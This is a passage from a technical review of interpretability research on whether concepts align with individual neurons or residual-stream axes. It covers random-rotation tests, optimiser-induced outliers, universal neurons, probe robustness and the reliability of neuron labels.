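The function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and the coordinates after $\sigma$ are the MLP neurons. The input $x$ comes from the residual stream. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so one can rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices and get practically the same function. If concepts line up with individual coordinates at all, we should therefore expect them to line up with MLP neurons rather than with the coordinates of the residual stream. This is a reason to test MLP neurons, but it doesn't guarantee a match, since a network can still spread a concept over many of them.

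### Moving the activation function to other axes

If the activation function causes the alignment, applying it along different axes should move the alignment too. Bird tested this in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, by applying tanh along a chosen set of axes instead of the neurons' own. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR). Bird trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, left out normalisation, and studied a layer with no activation function directly before it, so that little else could single out an axis.

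The Spotlight Resonance Method then measures where the activation vectors cluster:

1. Choose two of the axes, which together define a plane.
2. Turn a direction $b(\theta)$ through a full circle in that plane, starting at the first axis.
3. At each angle, find the share of activation vectors whose cosine similarity with $b(\theta)$ is at least $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat for every pair of axes.

With $\varepsilon = 0.9$, the "spotlight" is a cone that reaches about 26 degrees to each side of its centre. If activations cluster around the axes, the share of activations inside the cone rises whenever the cone passes an axis.

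The share was close to zero at every angle before training, but afterwards it rose and fell in step with the tanh axes. In a network with ten neurons, Bird repeated the sweep with random axes and with the neurons' own axes. Neither produced a regular pattern, though the neurons' axes gave one small peak. This is good causal evidence because the alignment followed the tanh function.

Images can cluster around an axis that doesn't match a concept. In some planes the share reached around 90% of the test images. Cones this narrow around perpendicular axes don't overlap, so nearly all of those images must have pointed the same way. That looks more like a common offset than a concept that some images have and others lack.

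Bird also ran the sweep separately for images with different labels. A few directions in a larger CIFAR network seemed to respond to sea or sky, to vehicles and to eyes. Bird picked these planes by hand and calls the results preliminary. Other neurons showed no such differences between labels.

### Outliers in the residual stream

The residual stream has no activation function of its own, but its axes are still special. Tim Dettmers had noticed that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test batch.

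Their statistic is kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would point in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction behave like independent normal draws. A sum of several such features also has normal coordinates, so the 1,280 numbers in an activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3. The measured values were far higher, but they fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation.

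Elhage and colleagues then eliminated possible causes one at a time. LayerNorm, which rescales the stream before each block, treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. When they replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, the heavy tails remained. They also considered rounding errors, but rotating the trained model's weights barely changed its loss.

They also trained models with rotations built in. When every read and write used the same fixed rotation, the kurtosis in the stream was about 3, and the heavy tails appeared in the coordinates the blocks computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the normal one, so the special axes appear to be a side effect of training rather than a requirement for good performance.

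That left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause. Adam divides the update of each weight by a running average of that weight's recent gradient sizes, so its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. If the gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original coordinates. Plain gradient descent moves along (3, 4) in both cases.

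Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, tested whether Adam causes the outliers by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent and momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the outliers had plenty of time to appear. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the outliers in a model of this size, but the experiment doesn't show whether large models have further causes.

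A single coordinate can produce a high kurtosis. If one of 1,280 coordinates has the value 20 and the rest are standard normal draws, the kurtosis is about 74. That value is not evidence that concepts lie along the other 1,279 axes, or that the outlier matches a concept.

Newer optimisers could give different results. Muon replaces the update matrix $U\Sigma V^\top$ with $UV^\top$. Rotating the coordinates only rotates this update, so Muon doesn't favour the axes as Adam does. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models optimised with the two methods and finds lower activation kurtosis for Muon on four benchmarks, but describes the differences as small. On a fifth benchmark, Muon's kurtosis was slightly higher. The paper studies distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, so the models may have started from weights that Adam had already shaped, which might explain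 why the effect wasn't bigger.

### MLP neurons that recur across training runs

A neuron that means something might be expected to turn up again when the same model is trained from a different random start. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons in the MLP layers of five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seed. For each neuron $i$ of the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron of another model over 100 million tokens. They then did the same with randomly mixed layers of the other model and took the difference, averaged over the four other models:

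$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\right)$$

Here $\rho$ is a correlation with a neuron and $\bar\rho$ is a correlation with a random mixture of neurons from one layer. The mixture weights are independent normal draws. The mixtures aren't exactly perpendicular, as they would be under a rotation, but this hardly matters here because each one has a uniformly random direction and correlation ignores length.

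Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its $\varrho_i$ exceeds 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, met this threshold. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

A neuron has to do much better than a rotation to be counted in these numbers. If the 4,096 neurons in a layer were uncorrelated and equally variable, the best of 4,096 random directions would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with any one of them. A neuron with a counterpart at 0.4 would far exceed this baseline and still not count as universal. Real neurons are correlated, so the true baselines are presumably higher, but the 0.5 threshold is a choice, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists.

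*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice matters. The team repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Neurons with $\varrho$ above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

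The share of universal neurons rises during training at every threshold, and more than 80% of these neurons are still universal at the next checkpoint. Nandan and colleagues apply the threshold to each pair of models and then average the shares, so their 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 4.16%.

They also set neurons to zero and report that removing the universal ones changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. If this is literally true, GPT-2 small would work almost normally without about 94% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, and the control group may have been smaller than the description suggests.

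Universal neurons usually have clear interpretations. Among them, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for single words, for a comma in the previous position, for topics such as medicine, and for 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet. The inputs to $\sigma$ for universal neurons are usually negative and occasionally very positive. For other neurons, the inputs typically have a kurtosis of about 3 and no skew, as would those of a random mixture of many neurons.

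This suggests that a minority of MLP neurons are special and that many of the rest may be hard to distinguish from arbitrary directions. But Gurnee and colleagues used the rotated baseline only for the correlations between models. They assigned neurons to families with several hundred automatic tests, and in the main text they don't compare the neurons' scores on those tests with the scores of random directions.

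### Concepts along residual axes

De Varda and colleagues ran a rotation test with labelled concepts on the residual stream of models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. One family, Mamba, isn't a transformer. For every target, they compared the best coordinate's correlation on held-out data before and after random rotations.

The targets were residual coordinates of another language model, voxels in the brains of people reading sentences, and linguistic features. In the Wug test, for example, the feature is whether an invented word has the right ending. In the hypernymy test, it is whether a category fits, as with caterpillars and "other insects" rather than "other gems".

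| Target | Mean drop in correlation after rotation | Cases with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of another language model | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Voxels, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Voxels, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
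| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

All the differences are statistically significant after correction, but they are small. Between language models, for example, rotation lowers the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, so an arbitrary set of axes does nearly as well as the real one. For two Pythia models that differ only in their seed, the correlation starts higher, at 0.30, but drops by about the same amount.

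Part of the drop could come from differences in scale between coordinates, because a random rotation spreads a coordinate with a very large variance over all the axes. De Varda and colleagues removed the tokens with extreme activations, which helps with outlier tokens but not necessarily with outlier coordinates. They mention standardising the coordinates only for a separate analysis.

That analysis is reassuring, though. It trains a linear probe for each feature on standardised coordinates and tests whether a few coordinates carry most of the probe's weight. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the original axes than on rotated ones, and differences in scale can't easily explain this.

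de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the highest match scores, and it beat the original axes in all 12 models on every target. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". For a single yes-or-no feature, falling short of the best rotation is a weak criticism, because that rotation can simply place an axis along the direction a linear probe would find. One rotation fitted to all 16 feature tasks together did about as well as separate ones. This sounds more impressive than it is, since the 16 tasks involve only 23 labels or ratings and even the smallest models have room for 23 nearly perpendicular directions.

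The advantage of the original axes grows during training. In pairs of Pythia models at five sizes, the gap between original and rotated axes averaged 0.003 at random initialisation (not significantly different from zero) and 0.014 at the end of training. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000.

This timing fits an effect of the optimiser, and de Varda and colleagues name Adam as one possible source. They suggest that a residual coordinate may inherit its tuning from a few MLP neurons that write to it strongly. This explanation doesn't require the stream itself to favour its axes, but it remains a hypothesis. An obvious next step would be to repeat the concept test on a model trained without Adam.

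### Preferred directions in CLIP

Zhao and colleagues also use random rotations in the test they designed for CLIP, but to answer a different question. They put the embeddings of many images into a matrix $A$, one row per image, and factor it as $A = UDV^\top$. The columns of $U$ are the singular vectors, which describe how the images vary.

Two statistics measure structure in $U$. One is the average absolute excess kurtosis of its columns. The other, based on Varimax, measures how far the best possible rotation of $U$ concentrates each image on a few directions. The null distribution comes from rotating each embedding separately.

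Both statistics were far outside the null range for photographs from ImageNet, while embeddings made of pure noise gave p-values of 0.55 and 0.60. CLIP's embeddings of photographs therefore have preferred directions.

Whether those directions are neurons is something this test can't detect. Rotating all the embeddings by the same matrix $Q$ gives

$$AQ = UD(Q^\top V)^\top$$

$U$ hasn't changed, so both statistics stay the same. A version of CLIP with scrambled axes would give exactly the same result as the real one. The finding supports looking for concepts in CLIP's embeddings with methods that choose their own directions, as Zhao and colleagues go on to do, but it doesn't support labels for single coordinates.

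### Shared tuning in vision networks and brains

Comparing systems with one another requires no list of concepts. If two networks, or a network and a brain, independently develop similar axes, the axes are unlikely to be arbitrary. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) applied partial rotations to image networks and found that their axes agree more than chance would predict, across different architectures and training sets.

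*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reaches the more sceptical conclusion that networks "do not converge to a unique basis", which Gurnee and colleagues quote. The two findings are compatible because two networks can share many more axes than chance predicts without sharing all of them.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to brain recordings and convolutional networks. They report that axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes in these systems are much closer to the best possible rotation than those in language models.

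de Varda and colleagues suggest that language may be the reason, because one hidden state has to carry grammar, word meaning and much else at once. The type of layer is at least as plausible an explanation. Convolutional networks usually apply a function such as ReLU to each neuron, while the residual streams in the language study have no such function. Running the same test on the MLP neurons of those language models would help to separate the two.

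In the brain results for language, the correlations before rotation are very low, at 0.065 and 0.071, even though the analysis used only the 273 most reliable of 1,364 language-selective voxels. Each voxel pools the activity of many brain cells, so the result concerns the tuning of small brain regions rather than single cells. The test rotated only the language model's coordinates, and it shows that they match these regions slightly better than mixtures of them do.

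### Where alignment holds

| Network and layer | What the rotation test compared | Alignment with the original axes |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | Number of concepts with a detector | Strong; 80% fewer after rotation |
| Small autoencoders | Clustering of activations | Clear, but with the axes of the activation function |
| GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, MLP neurons | Correlation with neurons from another training run | Strong for a few per cent of neurons |
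| Language models up to 3 billion parameters, residual stream | Correlation with concepts, other models and voxels | Weak but consistent |
| CLIP, embeddings | Presence of any preferred directions | Unknown; the test ignores the axes |
| Vision networks and perceptual brain areas | Tuning shared between systems | Clear, and closer to the best rotation than in language models |

The most obvious gap is that none of these studies scores a list of concepts on a language model's MLP neurons and then repeats the search on rotated ones, as the AlexNet test did for conv5. People often label these neurons, and there is more reason to expect concepts to align with them than with any other part of the model.

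It is also unclear how a model's size affects its share of universal neurons. GPT-2 medium has a smaller share than GPT-2 small, which led Gurnee and colleagues to ask whether larger models have fewer universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size and also has a smaller share. The largest model in any of these language tests has 3 billion parameters, and its results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use, particularly if their developers used a different optimiser.

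## What a rotation test can and cannot show

If a layer has clearly more unique detectors than any of 20 or more random rotations of it, its neurons match concepts better than random directions do, given the concept list and match score used. The result could differ with another list. For example, a layer whose axes line up with objects might show no drop in unique detectors after rotation if the list contained only moods.

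Most people who run the test want to make the stronger claim that neuron 17 detects lamps, or that the network uses it to recognise lamps.

### From the layer to one neuron

Suppose the original layer has 60 unique detectors and a rotated one has 12, the same 80% drop as in AlexNet. The 12 are a rough guide to how many concepts a generic set of axes would match. It doesn't follow that 12 of the 60 labels are false, which would be a false discovery rate of 20%.

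Rotated axes are mixtures of the original neurons, so some of their matches come from neurons that really are aligned with a concept. An axis with a large weight on a good lamp neuron may also pass as a lamp detector. In the toy layer of twelve perfect detectors, all twelve rotated axes passed the 0.04 threshold. If we used the number of rotated matches to estimate the number of false labels, we would conclude that all twelve of the layer's labels were false, although all are correct.

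The count of unique detectors is also a count of concepts rather than neurons. If 100 neurons share the 60 labels and 80 rotated axes share the 12, the rotated layer has 20% as many unique detectors but 80% as many detectors overall. A rotated axis that passes isn't a false positive in the usual sense, because its overlap with the concept may well persist on new images.

With 20 rotations, we can count how many of the rotated layers have a detector for each concept. If all 20 have a "sky" detector and none has a "lamp" detector, a sky neuron needs a much higher score than a lamp neuron before we treat its match as more than chance. To identify which individual neurons meet that standard, we still have to compare each one with several thousand random directions.

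### Why random directions are easy to beat

If 256 independent neurons have equal variance and each perfectly detects its own concept, each neuron has a correlation of 1 with that concept. A randomly rotated axis weights the neurons so that the squared weights add up to 1, which makes a typical weight about 1/16. The axis's correlation with a concept equals the weight of that concept's neuron, and its best correlation with any of the 256 concepts averages only about 0.19.

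The mixture also loses the neurons' rare, high peaks. If all the neurons have the same excess kurtosis $\kappa$, a mixture with weights $w_i$ has

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{mix}} = \kappa \sum_i w_i^4, \qquad E\Big[\sum_i w_i^4\Big] = \frac{3}{n+2}$$

where the average is over random directions among $n$ neurons. A neuron that is on for 1% of inputs and off for the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A random mixture of 256 such neurons has about 1.1, which is close to the 0 of a normal distribution.

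Independence isn't necessary for this. Diaconis and Freedman proved that if a large collection of high-dimensional vectors have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to one another, their values along most directions are approximately normal, whatever other structure the data have. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (Meckes, 2008) adds explicit error bounds. The bound on the overall distance from a normal distribution is too loose to guarantee anything for 256 dimensions, so the kurtosis formula is a better guide for a layer of that size.

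Like Elhage and colleagues, *SpinQuant* (2024) reports that a random rotation lowers the kurtosis of a language model's activations, from above 200 in many layers to about 3. But heavy tails can survive the rotation if some inputs produce much longer activation vectors than others. Values along most directions then resemble a mixture of normal distributions with different widths. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011) analyses this general case.

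IoU and AUC depend only on how the inputs rank, so the shape of the activation distribution doesn't itself lower either score. The mixture scores badly because its top inputs come from many different concepts. Reshaping its activations to have the same peaks as a neuron's would leave the ranking, and therefore the score, unchanged.

So any layer whose neurons are each active on a few kinds of input will probably score higher than its rotations. One could object that this makes the test too easy, but this selectivity is the property being tested. *Projection pursuit for discrete data* (2008) treats directions along which data are far from normally distributed as interesting. If the neurons are each active on a few kinds of input and nearly all other directions aren't, then the neurons' axes are special.

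I think this reply is right about the axes, but it doesn't extend to the labels. Suppose each of the 256 neurons responds equally to ten unrelated concepts. Its correlation with any one of them is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, and the best correlation of a random mixture falls by the same factor, from 0.19 to 0.06. The neurons still outscore the mixtures by the same ratio, though none of them has a single meaning. The scores themselves therefore matter as well as the gap between neurons and mixtures.

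### Harder nulls

One way to make the test harder is to mix only a few neurons at a time. We can divide the 256 neurons at random into 64 groups of four and apply a separate random rotation within each group. This still preserves all the information in the layer. For independent, perfect detectors, the size of the groups has the following effect:

| Neurons in each mixture | Average share of excess kurtosis kept | Average correlation with the best-matching concept |
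|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.65 |
| 256 | 1% | 0.19 |

Mixtures of two or four neurons are still quite selective, so if the original neurons score clearly higher, the reason can't be that the null directions respond to a bit of everything. The gap will be smaller, though, so a score sensitive to small changes works better here than a count of detectors above a low threshold.

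Full and partial rotations also differ in their effects when engineers compress language models. Engineers often rotate activations before rounding them to four bits, because one very large value makes the rounding coarser for all the others. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measures spikiness by the crest factor, the largest value in an activation vector divided by the root mean square of all its values. The crest factor was between 7 and 47 without rotation and between 3.5 and 3.9 after a full rotation. For one layer input of Qwen3-4B, rotating 19 blocks of 512 coordinates separately left it at 7.0. This is only an analogy, because the crest factor compares the coordinates of a single vector rather than one axis across many inputs, but it suggests that rotating in blocks can preserve peaks that a full rotation removes.

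A second option is to rotate only among correlated neurons. Suppose three neurons are labelled "bed", "pillow" and "lamp", and all respond mainly to photos of bedrooms. Mixing them with neurons for cars and trees produces directions that match nothing in a bedroom very well. Mixing the three with one another produces directions that still respond to bedrooms, so the original neurons will match their labels better than these directions do only if they separate beds from pillows and lamps. This is probably the better test of a specific label.

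We can also rotate an untrained network with the same architecture. ReLU alone makes neurons differ from mixtures of neurons. If its inputs are normally distributed, its outputs have a kurtosis of about 5.4, while a random mixture of many independent outputs has a kurtosis of about 3. Some of the drop after rotation in a trained network might therefore not come from learning.

The comparison between the two networks should include counts as well as percentages. If rotation reduces the number of detectors from 60 to 12 in the trained network and from 5 to 1 in the untrained one, both drops are 80%, but the original axes have 48 more detectors than the rotated axes in the trained network and only 4 more in the untrained one.

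### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Storing more concepts than a layer has neurons is known as superposition. It works even with two neurons and three concepts, if activations can be negative:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer can detect a lamp by measuring how far the activations lie along the lamp direction. The result is 1 for a lamp and −0.5 for a dog or a boat, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0. If all three appear together, their activations add up to zero and the layer can't represent any of them. Superposition is therefore practical only when few concepts are present at once.

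When two neurons store three concepts in superposition, no rotation can give each concept its own axis. But a neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition. If the layer stores only "lamp" and "dog", in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes, both neurons respond to both concepts, and rotating by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. A random rotation test doesn't distinguish these cases. Searching for the best rotation can help, because a rotation that separates all the concepts exists only in the second case.

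A neuron can also appear to respond to several concepts when it responds to a single property missing from the concept list. For example, a neuron that is active for candles, televisions and fish tanks may respond to anything that glows in a dark room.

If superposition is common because layers are too small, wider layers should have more neurons with a single meaning. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 neurons. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, but conv5 had many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, didn't significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

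The increase is consistent with concepts having previously shared neurons, but 768 neurons also have three times as many chances to pass the threshold. Rotating the wider layer would show how much of the increase comes from the extra chances, because the rotated layer has the same number of axes.

### From better than random to best

A neuron can easily beat random directions without being the best direction for its concept. Suppose "lamp" lies along an equal mixture of four independent neurons in a layer of 256. Each of the four has a correlation of 0.5 with "lamp", while the best axis of a random rotation reaches about 0.19, so all four would do well in the test. Their equal mixture has a correlation of 1, but random directions will almost never come close to it.

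We can find such a mixture by fitting a direction to the labels, as a linear probe does. On the data used for fitting, the optimal direction does at least as well as the best single neuron, because every neuron is itself a direction. A fair comparison therefore has to use new data.

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) takes the images that most activate a neuron, clusters them and looks for a concept vector for each cluster. The network's activations were much more similar to these vectors than to the neurons' directions. That supports looking beyond single neurons, but the comparison is biased against neurons. If all 256 neurons in a layer are equally active on an image, the activation vector has a cosine similarity of only 1/16 with any one neuron's direction, even if that neuron detects the concept in the image perfectly.

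Fitted directions can also mislead. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted a direction for each of 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. For each object, they collected 50 images that the fitted direction, or probe, wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to tell these apart from ordinary images without the object.

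The second probe was therefore trained without any images labelled "horse", for example, but still had to recognise horses. On average across all objects, these probes were 74% accurate, compared with 81% for the normal ones and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the normal directions for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms.

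Much of the accuracy seems to come from an object's usual surroundings. The direction for "car" also responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to check for sky. (Some of the supposed mistakes may have been images of the object that lacked a label, which would make the second kind of probe look better than it should.)

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The accuracy of the standard probes fell from 83% to 55%. Probes that learned to predict the object's location in the image did worse on normal images, at 63%, but fell only to 59%. A version of these probes that used the same weights at every position did best on the new backgrounds, at 61%.

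Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may explain some of the drop, but probably not a fall almost to chance. High accuracy on ordinary photos is therefore weak evidence that a fitted direction represents the object rather than its usual background. The same applies to neurons, so the best neuron for each object should go through the same test before anyone concludes that the fitted direction is better.

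Sparse autoencoder latents are another alternative to neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues count neurons, linear combinations of neurons and these latents as units, so we can run the same concept search on all of them. The comparison needs equal numbers of candidates. An autoencoder with 16,384 latents has 64 times as many chances to match "lamp" as a layer with 256 neurons, so we should compare the neurons with random samples of 256 latents as well as with the full set.

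A comparison between latents and neurons also needs a random control for the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored nearly as well as normal ones on several measures, so when a latent outscores a neuron, the advantage may not come from what the autoencoder learned.

### When rotation doesn't reduce the count

A network that fails the test may still represent the concepts along other directions, where a linear probe can find them. We can construct such a case by randomly rotating a layer that passes the test and treating the result as the original. The rotated layer contains the same information, but further random rotations will no longer lower its count on average.

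Trained networks can behave like this too. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues applied the *Network Dissection* rotation test to three networks trained on ImageNet. In a normal ResNet-50, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units. When they removed the ReLU at the end of each residual block and trained the network again, rotation made no difference. In a version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

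The modified ResNet-50 is the more informative comparison, since ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways. The result fits the theory that activation functions tie concepts to neurons. But both networks without the final ReLU had far fewer concepts with a detector before rotation, so the number could not fall as far. Rotation can increase the number if many of the original neurons are nearly silent or duplicate one another, because it spreads the information over all the axes.

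A network can have fewer detectors without performing worse. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, the number of detectors fell significantly, but accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% for retrained copies of the original. They suggest that normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. This is speculative, because batch normalisation rescales each channel separately and doesn't itself mix them.

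After a failed test, labels for single neurons have little support, but it still makes sense to look for concepts along fitted directions. It is also worth checking whether the test could have detected alignment, because a count that stays flat under rotation is not very informative if the original layer has only five detectors, or if its scores are so high that mixtures pass the threshold too.

### From alignment to use

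If we rotate a layer's activations after ReLU and then undo the rotation, the network behaves exactly as before. But the original layer may pass the rotation test while the rotated one fails it, so the test can't establish whether the network uses a concept.

Before ReLU, the choice of axes does affect the computation. Godfrey and colleagues work out which invertible matrices $A$ have a counterpart $B$ such that

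$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

If a matrix is applied to a layer's neurons before the ReLU, changing the next layer's weights can undo it for all inputs only if the matrix just reorders the neurons and multiplies each by a positive number. A random rotation does more than this, so the next layer's weights can't undo it.

They also checked this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 to about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer before its ReLU, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling the neurons did. By contrast, when Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet on activations rotated after ReLU, the rotation made almost no difference.

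The CIFAR-10 experiment shows that the neurons' axes matter to how such a network computes. But it uses no concept labels, and we would expect a similar loss of accuracy in a network whose neurons matched no concept on the list.

Interventions can test whether a network uses a unit, and rotated axes can serve as a control for them too. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* compares removing single units with removing random directions, and finds that the units matter more for individual classes but only slightly more for overall accuracy.

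## Testing whether one neuron's label holds

A neuron's label can be wrong even if their match scores higher than matches with shuffled labels and thousands of random directions. For instance, the concept list may have lacked a better word. More randomisation won't reveal this mistake, so we have to test the label with inputs and measurements that the original search didn't use.

### Other data

BERT turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, and the top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with a date. In the top sentences from novels, people took documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Someone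 who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing label for the neuron.

Neuron 221 wasn't unusual. Two annotators looked at each of many sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Because random directions did as well as neurons, the patterns are no evidence that these neurons were special. (The vectors come from the residual stream, where later rotation tests found only weak alignment with the axes.)

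Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to the geometry of the vectors. Sentences from one collection occupy their own region of the space, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from one edge of that region and often have similar meanings. Their common theme is a property of that edge, which differs between collections. A few odd sentences also recur across neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained after the team removed the most remote 10% of Quora sentences, so such outliers can't be the whole explanation.

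Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across collections. The team divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. They tested 915 common words. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, and about 1.6% showed one in the same direction in all four collections. We would expect only about 0.06% if the collections were unrelated. The words that showed such trends for the most neurons include "can", "is" and "was", which are much less interesting as labels than song meanings.

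The study covers one model and mainly its last layer, so it is unclear how common the illusion is in newer models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by studying neurons that promote a particular next word and by using The Pile, a mixture of many text sources. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these sources. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if it peaked in only one kind of text.

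It's better to look at the top examples from each source separately, because when the sources are mixed, the one with the highest activations can supply all the top examples. If the label fits only one source, we can still keep it, but only for that kind of input.

### The whole activation range

A neuron's top examples can't show whether its label is too broad. For example, "animal" fits every top image of a neuron that responds only to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues designed two tests of match scores based on this problem. Both start with a neuron and its correct label, or the best one available.

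The missing-labels test deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds the concept's label to random inputs until twice as many inputs have it, which imitates a label that is too broad. To pass each test, a match score has to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. This has to hold both for neurons in real networks and for simulated neurons that match their concepts perfectly.

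Only five of 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to average precision. The others mostly failed because of rare concepts. Suppose a concept is present in one input out of 10,000, and a neuron is on for exactly those inputs and off for all others:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
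|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Share of active inputs that have the concept | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.99998 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

Accuracy hardly changes because neuron and label still agree on the thousands of inputs where both are absent. AUC barely reacts to missing labels. Deleting half of them puts a few highly active inputs among the 9,999 or so without the concept, and a random comparison almost never picks one of them. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "inverse AUC", and use "AUC" for the one with the roles of neuron and concept exchanged, which fails the extra-labels test instead.)

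When human raters check a label against top images, they measure the quantity in the third row of the table, which doesn't fall when the label becomes too broad.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of score. Correlation passes when it is calculated from all inputs, but when Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 highly active inputs and 25 random ones, it fell in the extra-labels test for only 60% of real neurons. Bills and colleagues scored their explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons on a similar mixture of five top examples and five random ones.

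Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but whose explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears among the five random examples. If one example in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5%, so the incorrect explanation will almost certainly get a perfect score.

They then tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scores of at least 0.8. The neurons were active on only 64% of the test strings that fitted the explanation, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted it. A neuron with the explanation "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in another about the Declaration of Independence. The F1 score was 0.56 for the real pairs of neurons and explanations and zero for random pairs. The explanations therefore contain real information, but much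 less than a score of 0.8 suggests.

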